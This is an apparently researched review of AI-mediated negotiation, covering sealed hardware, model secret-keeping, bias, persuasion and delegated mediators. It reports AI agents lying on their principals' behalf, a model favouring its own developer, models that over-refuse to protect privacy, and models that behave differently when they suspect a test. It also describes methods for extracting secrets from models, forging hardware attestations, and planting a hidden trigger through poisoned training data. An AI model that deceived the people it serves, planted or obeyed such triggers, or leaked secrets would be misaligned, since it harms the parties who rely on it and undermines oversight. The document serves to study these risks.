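A language model in sealed hardware can still repeat a secret in its answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a working version of the Google proposal with safeguards against this. Its developers trained small open models to resist questions designed to extract secrets. Another model checks each answer and rewrites any that would reveal a secret. The system also generates the same number of tokens every time, because an observer could otherwise estimate an answer's length from how long it took to generate.

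The developers report that the system leaked a negligible amount of protected information in tests on public collections of documents and questions, and that its performance on unrelated tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But the system relies on a list of the items it must protect, such as names and places. In bargaining, the terms of a deal can reveal a party's limit even if the model never mentions it.

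Another approach is to restrict the answers the model can give. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an auditor that examines private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". He tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so allowing 40 questions per session caps the leak at 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a large program but more than enough to reveal a party's price limit, so a mediator in a price dispute would need a much tighter cap.

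Rowstron's auditor can run a small model inside the sealed hardware or send material to a stronger commercial model outside it. The prototype used an outside model, so the company running that model could see some of the private files. Rowstron calls this a large compromise but expects sealed AI chips to make it unnecessary eventually.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

A program in sealed hardware can also delete the information it was given, whereas a human mediator cannot forget on request. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a problem identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it.

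Suppose an invention is worth 100 with a buyer's investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor explains it, the buyer can copy it without paying. The inventor therefore keeps it secret and gets 40, and the buyer gets nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues propose that each side send an AI agent into the sealed hardware. The inventor's agent explains the whole idea to the buyer's agent, which has a fixed budget. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

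The buyer can no longer take the idea without paying, so the inventor loses nothing by disclosing all of it. In the model, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and each side ends up 30 better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with perfect agents and sufficiently secure hardware, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure followed by a deal.

The theorem does not solve the problem of lying about soft information, because it assumes that the buyer's agent can see what the idea is worth once it has the details, and that both sides know what the inventor could earn alone. If the inventor could earn 40 alone but persuaded the buyer that the figure was 60, an equal split of the apparent gain would raise the price from 70 to 80.

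Cryptographic proofs could show a buyer selected facts about an invention, but the buyer might ask for the wrong ones. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant. An agent that can examine the whole product would avoid this mistake.

Forgetting could also help in disputes where a party holds out to gain a reputation for stubbornness. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies parties that can commit to forgetting and show the other side that they have forgotten. If both sides forget the offers made in failed talks, neither can use those talks to build a reputation. But each side's owner would still know that the talks had failed.

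### When the agents make mistakes or the hardware fails

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that sometimes offer the wrong price. The buyer's budget limits overpayments, and the inventor's agent rejects underpayments. In one example, ideas are worth anything from 0 to 1 and the inventor should receive 60% of the value. Without a budget limit, the buyer stops making a profit on average once errors can reach 0.4 in either direction. A limit raises that threshold to 0.6.

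They conclude that the arrangement tolerates large errors and preserves most of the benefits. But in their model, the inventor's agent rejects even the smallest underpayment, so if errors are equally likely in both directions, half of all deals fail. A more flexible agent could save many of those deals. In the example with a price of 70, the inventor would do better accepting 65 than walking away with 40.

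To protect against faulty hardware, the parties could split a secret between sealed machines run by different providers. Stephenson and colleagues consider a secret split among five providers, three of which would have to collude to steal it. They assume that three colluding providers would face a 4.4% chance of detection, and that each provider caught would lose $7.5 billion. They estimate that stealing the secret would then be profitable only if it was worth more than about $1 billion.

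This figure depends heavily on guesses about detection and penalties, and an outside attacker would not have a cloud business to lose. A language model also has to read an idea to judge it, so the machines must either reassemble the secret in one place or use the slow cryptographic methods that sealed hardware was meant to avoid.

### Do AI agents disclose more when they have protection?

According to the theory, an inventor's agent should disclose everything once the hardware protects it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Ten models answered a potential buyer's questions about ten inventions under four conditions, with five repeats of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

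| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The talks had no hardware protection | 0.303 |
| The talks were in sealed hardware, with no proof | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The same claim, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of protection raised disclosure by almost half, but a passing check added little on average. The effect of a passing check varied widely between models. Disclosure by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the check passed, while disclosure by OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed.

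Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models recognise danger but cannot reliably recognise safety. However, the models were not in sealed hardware, and the check's result was simulated. Some caution is reasonable, because a model receives only text, which a dishonest host could fake. The rise in disclosure after a bare claim is more worrying, because anyone can make one. The parties could avoid relying on the models' judgement by checking the attestation themselves before handing over secrets.

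An earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park used Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and plan their moves in secret. Language models negotiated either in ordinary talks or in protected ones, which stayed secret if the players failed to reach a pact. With protection, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

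They suspect that the models did not recognise the protection, so they ran the later experiment. Players may instead need a record of earlier conversations to build trust. The trial does not show which explanation is right.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of sealed hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let an attacker with physical access to the machine extract secrets. Fixing their shared cause would require changing the chip. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD and undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

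The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix because its product is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said such attacks remained outside the scope of its protections. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's current firmware does check for one related type of attack when the machine starts.

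Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the secret used for attestation from an older generation of AMD server chips. An attacker with this secret can forge attestations. Asad and colleagues report that AMD patched the flaw that the attack first exploits.

A forged attestation would be especially damaging in mediation. The host could run a program that copied both sides' secrets, while each party saw a valid signature for the program it had approved.

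Attestation may also be exposed to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 without disclosing the details. AMD signs its attestations with an elliptic curve, though a larger one than the 256-bit curves under suspicion.

### Who the parties still have to trust

Asad and colleagues say AMD's technology replaces trust in many parties with trust in one. The bargainers must trust the chip maker not to build in a backdoor, lose its signing keys or leave serious flaws in the chip's internal software. A language model usually also needs an AI chip, whose maker they must trust in the same way.

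They must also trust the host not to tamper physically with the machine, even though the design assumes that the host's software may be hostile. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres make physical attacks harder, but this protects against intruders, not against the host itself. Two companies could rent a machine from a cloud provider that neither controls. Two hostile states would have more trouble finding a neutral host, and the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American.

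Someone also has to inspect the mediation program. Companies can hire auditors, but an attestation is of little use if the code is secret. Shumailov and colleagues say that, in practice, full attestation requires open software and an open model. But an open model lets a party search its own copy in advance for inputs that mislead the mediator.

In early 2025 they also warned that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips neither kept data in the chip's memory confidential nor guaranteed its deletion after a session. Operators had to isolate the machines and turn them off and on again. The parties therefore have to trust the host, or an auditor on site, to delete the data properly.

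### Prototypes and public funding

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out sealed hardware that can run language models, so two companies could try this kind of mediation now. The prototypes described above have been tested on public documents and research code, not on real disputes.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), is spending £49.8 million on tools that let AI agents deal with each other securely. The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), says that secure hardware is practical now but offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. It recommends the hardware for dealings with little at stake, and cryptography for more important ones that involve little computation or can tolerate long delays. One of the programme's goals is "verifiable forgetting", which would let companies share sensitive data in merger talks and confirm afterwards that it was deleted.

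Some of this research comes from people with a stake in the technology. ARIA funded Bottazzi and Park's experiment and employs Rowstron. Asad and colleagues work for a confidential-computing company, and Stephenson works for Pantera Capital, an investment firm.

The main test planned under ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is an Arena in the UK where AI agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

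## What must be true of the model before both sides could trust it?

Even on perfect hardware, attestation shows only which model is running, not whether it deserves the parties' trust. The design by Shumailov and colleagues assumes that someone has already checked the model for hidden flaws, and they acknowledge that making sure a model works as intended and without bias remains a challenge. A mediator model has to keep each side's secrets, resist pressure from either side, treat both alike, follow its announced rule and have no hidden loyalty.

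### Keeping secrets in conversation

Most language models learn from conversations with a single user, whose instructions they try to satisfy. A mediator has two users and must keep track of which information came from whom. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, the model guarded sensitive information, such as a salary database. It had to answer authorised staff and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claimed to have permission.

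| Model | Privacy score (out of 100) | Usefulness to authorised staff (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Some models protected secrets mainly by refusing too often. Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, which is a reason for a mediator to take only one report from each side.

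A mediator's task is harder than a gatekeeper's, because it must use one side's secret to choose terms for the other without revealing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what AI agents do when pressed about a secret. In a simulated company, agents divided up work on behalf of four employees. Two of the agents knew from private messages that their employee refused to work with a colleague because of past harassment, and other agents kept asking them for their reasons. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents that knew revealed whom their employee wanted to avoid. A general instruction cut this to 29%, and a strong, specific one cut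 it to 1%.

But honesty declined as secrecy improved. The share of agents that avoided deception fell from 38% to about 20% under either instruction. Before posting a message, agents tended to check whether it named anyone, but not what a reader could infer from it.

Each of those agents represented one side, so this is only indirect evidence about mediators. The best rule for the two rivals of unknown strength never requires the mediator to lie. But if the mediator talks with the parties, one of them may ask a question such as "Is my rival weak?", and even a refusal could reveal something if the mediator answers other questions freely.

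A model can also leak a number it never states. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a number secret, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. But a decoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6's answers recovered 82% of its four-digit secrets, whereas a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries.

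This probably happens because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and the number's absence reveals it. Forceful instructions made the leakage worse. The decoder identified 5% of the digits, no better than chance, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction, and 64% when it had a long, emphatic policy. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, and two of the eight models never leaked four-digit secrets at a rate above chance. Still, a party's price limit is a number that a mediator would have to keep secret.

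The parties should not see the model's written reasoning either. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were told to release information only to users with the right password. The models' reasoning frequently contained the confidential information. Hiding the reasoning protects secrets but makes it harder for the parties to judge whether the mediator was fair.

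### Resisting pressure from one side

A mediator has to listen to each side's case without simply favouring the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models decided 15 real appeals on which the original judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of these and other models chose the winner.

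The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of its cases on average, depending on the judge, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. In the most lopsided pairings, it won between 63% and more than 90%. Some of this advantage is justified, because a better argument ought to count in a hard case. But reversing the order in which the judge saw the two parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, which is much harder to defend.

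Mediators also meet each side alone, where a party can argue without the other side replying. Suttle and Lillis tested one-sided persuasion too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw an argument against its earlier decision but not the decision itself, and 55% of the time when it saw the decision followed by the same kind of argument. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less than 20% of the time in both cases. A mediator model should therefore not show one party a provisional recommendation and invite objections in private, unless tests show that it can withstand them.

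Rhetoric can sway a model even on questions with a right answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques, including appeals to emotion and authority, on models grading solutions to math problems. The techniques raised the grades, and warnings in the prompt only partly helped.

A mediator can deter lying even if it is sometimes fooled. In the conflict example with checks, a weak party has no reason to lie if the mediator catches at least two of every nine false claims. But a party that found a trick that worked eight times in nine would use it, because the mediator would catch only one in nine of its false claims.

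### Treating both sides alike

A random error is equally likely to hurt either side, but a biased mediator would favour the same side every time. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models descriptions of invented conflicts, then swapped only the names of the attacking and defending countries, so the models' legal analysis should have stayed the same. Another model scored the differences between the paired answers from 0 to 15.

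The models' average scores for countries in real conflict or political tension ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Every model was 0.50 to 2.11 points more even-handed with fictional countries and with countries that had no recent conflict. Some models also refused the task or rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries.

The bias does not always favour the country where the model was built. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests to help users gain power or take it from someone else. Whether the user was on the American or the Chinese side changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both the American and the Chinese models were slightly more likely to help take power from the American side.

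The user's identity mattered more when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of a refusal then roughly doubled for requests to gain or shift power, and rose by 43% for requests that models often refuse but that shift no power. This could matter in a dispute between a person and an AI system, although refusing to help someone is different from giving them worse terms. Individual models also refused much more often in some languages than in others, so two parties who wrote in different languages might not get equal treatment.

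An average across models can hide a strong bias in one of them. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) examined four East Asian disputes, including the one between South Korea and Japan over the Dokdo/Takeshima islands. A Korean model consistently supported Korea's position, even when the question was in another language, while a Japanese model showed no clear bias.

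A model may also favour the company that made it. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A mediator with this bias would be a poor choice for any dispute in which its developer, or a competitor, had a stake.

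The parties could reduce these biases by removing names, translating both sides' submissions into one language, and running the model twice, with the order of the submissions reversed the second time. If the two runs gave different results, the case could go to a human. But a full account of a border dispute will usually identify the countries even without their names.

### Following the announced rule

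Models follow instructions less reliably when their users' interests conflict. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94% of instructions correctly when the users' requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted. Telling a model not to lie may not make it more honest. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, 30 out of 100 still made false claims, compared with 28 out of 100 without the instruction.

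The rule for the two rivals is unusually demanding because it sometimes requires the mediator to end talks between parties who could have settled. None of these experiments tested whether a language model would do so. But the model doesn't have to make that decision itself. It can judge only whether each side has proved its strength, while an ordinary program applies the rule and makes the random draw.

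### Hidden tampering

Someone who helps train a model could give it a loyalty that appears only in certain conversations, such as those that mention a particular company. Developers screen the training data for this kind of tampering, but the screening can miss it.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each requested by a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and training a copy of the same model on them had no visible effect. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones that didn't involve Michael. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

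The ordinary lists seem to have taught the model that the name mattered, not the task. The same method also made a model give harmful answers more often under a trigger prompt, 16% of the time, up from about 7%. Someone who tested the suspicious data on its own would have found little wrong with it.

Inspecting the model itself may reveal more than inspecting its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that further training on a narrow subject causes changes in a model's internal activity that simple tools can detect and that reveal the subject. The parties would need access to the model's internals, and preferably to an earlier version for comparison. Tampering spread across a large amount of ordinary training data might leave fainter traces.

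### Testing a mediator before using it

Both parties can test a mediator on invented disputes before they trust it with a real one. If it makes no serious error in 300 varied tests, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors in similar cases is below 1%. They can also swap names, languages and the order of arguments, and each can try to extract the other's invented secrets.

Tests show only how the model behaves in similar disputes, and a single name or phrase can make a dispute different if it triggers a hidden loyalty. Even a million tests without that trigger would miss the loyalty. The parties should therefore include their own names, old contracts and past correspondence in the tests, although a saboteur could choose a trigger that they wouldn't think of. Recent models also often treat a situation as a possible test, as Taraz and colleagues noticed in some of their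 models, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over to a real dispute.

### Allowing only a few fixed answers

Many of these risks shrink if the model can't write freely. In the conflict example, the system could allow only four recommendations: 70/30 for A, 70/30 for B, an equal split, or a walk-out.

| Risk | What the limit prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | revealing a secret through wording or lists of numbers | what a party can infer from the recommendation |
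| Pressure | coaxing out the other side's secrets | talking the model into misjudging the evidence |
| Bias | slanted descriptions of one side | worse terms for one side |
| Hidden loyalty | passing on documents or detailed secrets | choosing recommendations that favour one side |

The last risk can be serious even though the model has only four possible answers. Suppose the mediator can't check claims, and the model makes the random draw itself but secretly favours A. When A is strong and B is weak, the model always recommends a 70/30 split in A's favour. When A is weak and B is strong, it always recommends an equal split. Averaged over all disputes, this moves 5% of the prize from B to A. If A is strong and knows the model favours it, A can also infer B's type from every recommendation.

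B would struggle to prove that anything was wrong, because an honest mediator could have made each of those recommendations. Under the honest rule, a strong B would receive a 70/30 offer in 5 out of 16 disputes. It would have to go through eight disputes without such an offer before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%.

If an ordinary program makes the draw, using random numbers from both sides, the model can no longer cheat in this way. But if the model checks claims of strength, it can still misjudge the evidence. The parties can limit this risk by asking narrow questions whose answers a human could verify later, such as whether a firm's cash reserve was below a certain figure.

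A model limited to fixed answers cannot draft new terms, and drafting them was the AI mediator's main contribution in Yang and Nyarko's experiment. Companies could use a restricted model until they agree on a price and then let another model write freely, since most secrets are less dangerous to reveal by then.

### Legal duties and demands for records

The parties may also want legal protection from the company that runs the mediator. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive personal data should be *information fiduciaries*, with a duty, much like a doctor's or lawyer's, not to use people's information against them.

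Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would do little except head off stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciaries often owe duties to several people at once, and that the objection confuses a company's duties with those of its managers.

Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two people in a single deal and doesn't make money from their information. It would be somewhat stronger if one party were also a major customer of the AI company. A fiduciary duty might let a party claim compensation after a leak, but it would not by itself let the company refuse a court order.

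Laws on mediation offer more protection against courts, but they were written for human mediators. The Uniform Mediation Act, which about a dozen US states have adopted, generally lets the parties keep what they said in mediation out of court, with exceptions such as threats of violence. It defines a mediator as "an individual", so a session run entirely by software might not qualify. The European Union's 2008 Mediation Directive, which refers to the mediator as a "third person", generally protects mediators and those who help administer a mediation from having to give evidence in civil and commercial cases, but it does not cover criminal investigations. Appointing a human mediator who uses the AI system as a tool would probably give the parties stronger legal protection.

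Where no such protection applies, a court can order an AI company to hand over its records. In 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can demand data that an American provider controls on servers abroad.

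If the mediator runs in sealed hardware and deletes everything after each session, the company will have no records to hand over if it is later ordered to. A government could instead order the company to record future sessions. That would normally require changing the program, and parties who checked its fingerprint would notice the change before they disclosed anything. But a court could still order the parties to testify about what they told the mediator, or to produce their own copies, unless mediation law protected them.

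## What if the parties hand over the decision as well as the information?

The mediators described so far hear both sides' secrets and recommend terms, but each party still decides what to do. A party could also let the mediator act for it. This would help most in disputes where each side gains by ignoring a recommendation.

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz) uses a version in which each party gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each party gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A mediator that only recommends actions cannot change this, because a party told to cooperate gains by disobeying.

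*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies a mediator that acts for any party that delegates to it but cannot force anyone to delegate. In this example, the mediator promises to cooperate for both parties if both delegate, and to defect for a party that delegates alone. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
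| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

A never does worse by delegating than by acting directly. If B delegates, A gets 4 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting directly. If B cooperates or defects directly, A gets as much by delegating as by defecting. The same is true for B, so both can delegate and get 4 each. They could still both defect directly, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

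The mediator in this example needs to know only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show in *Group Dominant Strategies* that for delegating to be the best choice for every group of players, whatever the rest do, a mediator usually must also see the other players' choices before it acts. A mediator on a computer network might be able to do this, but one that learned of a surprise attack only afterwards could not.

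Punishing those who don't delegate can also hurt those who do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of people reserving restaurants with limited space. To punish one person who did not delegate, the mediator sends everyone else to the same restaurant, so many of them go hungry too.

### Delegation when the parties have secrets

If the two rivals of unknown strength handed control of their forces to the mediator, its threat to walk out would be believable, because they could not reach a settlement after it left.

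The risk of war would still be 12.5%, because a mediator that controls both sides is in effect an arbitrator, and in this model an arbitrator does no better than a mediator without that control. Delegation makes the parties' promises and threats believable, but they may still misreport their private information.

### Language models that vote on a mediator

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test delegated mediators with language models. Six models played four games in which selfish choices hurt everyone, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each player proposed a rule for the mediator, the players voted, and each then decided whether to delegate under the winning rule.

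The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 without help, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts that let players pay each other for cooperating. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each scored above 0.85, but the older GPT-4o scored only 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified its best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

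*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) reported a longer simulation, in which eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received a swap offer could also cheat by taking the other agent's goods and delivering nothing.

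Before trading began, the agents proposed and voted on rules for the mediator. A rule set out what the mediator would do if both parties to a trade delegated, and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel. The agents then chose whether to delegate each trade. From round 51, the researchers added traders that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34.

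| Arrangement | Gain per honest agent, rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

When the mediator was available, it handled 57.8% of trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other trades and suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating. Contracts did worse than talk alone, partly because agents rejected many of them or let them expire, and broke 21% of those that came due.

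Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market. The most damaging version cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the first version raised them by 14%. The researchers think the first saboteurs helped by giving honest agents more chances to trade, but such a large rise may also mean that results vary widely between runs.

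Ng and Shen told agents in the prompt that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection", so the simulation doesn't show how often agents would have delegated without encouragement. Ng and Shen also don't report which rule won the vote. Like the shorter games, the simulation mainly tested protection against cheating. Every agent valued goods by the same formula, so none had an unusual cost or price limit to hide.

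### Programs that read each other

Bargainers that are programs may not need a mediator to act for them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before choosing an action. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma above, each gets 4. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

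But requiring an exact match is fragile, because two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

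The drawback is that cheating sometimes succeeds. If the program cooperates outright 5% of the time, a player that always defects gets 6 in those cases and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.25, still far less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

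### Revealing a secret only to a program that won't exploit it

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this idea to parties with secrets. Each party's program examines the other's. If the other program will reveal its party's secret and carry out its part of an agreed outcome, the program does the same. Otherwise, it keeps the secret and acts to hold down the other party's payoff.

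In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the weak point, but not on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The second country therefore refuses inspection even when it is strong. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers too little and they fight.

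With conditional disclosure, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first country's program was bound to offer acceptable terms and not exploit the weak point. Ordinary proof fails here because it reveals too much, but conditional disclosure limits what the first country can do with the information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that parties with such programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives every type at least what it would expect if the other side kept its own information secret and punished that type. The outcome no longer has to be incentive compatible, because nobody can misreport a type. The buyer with a value of 0.8 and the seller with a value of 0.6, who missed a deal under midpoint bidding, could prove their values and trade at 0.7, and the two rivals of unknown strength could always settle.

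The result depends on strong assumptions:

- each side can confirm that the program it examines is the one that will act
- a party can withhold its secret but cannot fake it
- both sides choose their programs at the same time
- they begin with the same beliefs about how likely each type is
- they share a source of random numbers
- their programs aim for the same outcome.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no existing AI system or human institution was transparent enough to meet this standard. They also designed a version based on simulation, which doesn't require the programs to match exactly. If those programs cooperate outright 1% of the time, a party can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating.

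Even a perfect inspection of a program may not reveal its owner's private information. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 but instructs its program to pay no more than 85. The seller's program can confirm that the limit is 85, but the buyer has now lied in its instructions instead of in its report. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that parties cannot choose their own types.

### Is this better than a third party?

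Conditional disclosure needs no mediator who learns both secrets, but a party may expose its secret by letting the other side read its program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on something the other agent had refused to disclose.

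They argue that the box is not a mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions. But the parties would have to trust the box much as they would trust sealed hardware that ran a mediator. The box's main advantage is that the parties don't need to agree on a neutral model.

A mediator can also reveal less to each party about the other, which matters if they expect to bargain again. When two programs disclose their secrets and settle, each side learns the other's type. A mediator that checks claims of strength in confidence can guarantee peace between the two rivals too, but a strong party then learns its rival's type in only one case in eight.

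### Incompatible demands

Parties can still fight after they have shared all their private information. In the first worked example, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.65 once A knows that B is tough. Suppose A has bound its program to demand 0.65 for A, and B has bound its program to demand 0.5 for B. The demands add up to 1.15, so war follows even though both sides know that a deal exists.

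*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, written by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, examines this problem. In its model, two AI systems each commit to a program, such as one that never accepts less than half. Bargaining begins once each system knows the other's program. If the programs make incompatible demands, each system does what it committed to do if talks fail, which may be to fight.

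Before then, a system may choose not to learn about the other's commitments, so that the other has less reason to commit to a high demand. But both may reason this way, and each may commit to a high demand without seeing the other's commitment. A delay in checking commitments has a similar effect. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, for example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

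The ability to make binding commitments, which conditional disclosure requires, can therefore also cause a war. A mediator might prevent this by collecting both sides' demands before either became binding, but only if both sides went to the mediator before committing themselves.

### Making failed talks less costly

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proposed a different remedy, called a *safe Pareto improvement*. This is an agreed change to how the parties bargain that leaves no side worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of replacing a war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

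When A and B make incompatible demands, a lottery gives A an expected 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and it gives a tough B 0.4 instead of 0.35. They don't have to agree on which division is fair.

DiGiovanni leaves private information out of the bargaining model and doubts that including it would change which remedies are most promising. But private information can make this remedy harder to adopt. Suppose A again thinks B is equally likely to be tough or soft. With war as the alternative, A demands 0.9 and averages 0.7. If a lottery replaces war, a soft B expects 0.4 from refusing and gets only 0.1 from accepting, so it refuses, as a tough B does. A's average then falls to 0.6, so A won't agree to the lottery.

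A would agree if it could verify that a soft B's program would still accept 0.1, as it would if the war were real. A's average would then rise to 0.75. DiGiovanni calls a related condition *participation independence*, meaning that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side has joined the scheme. Checking this requires knowing how a program would have behaved in a situation that did not arise.

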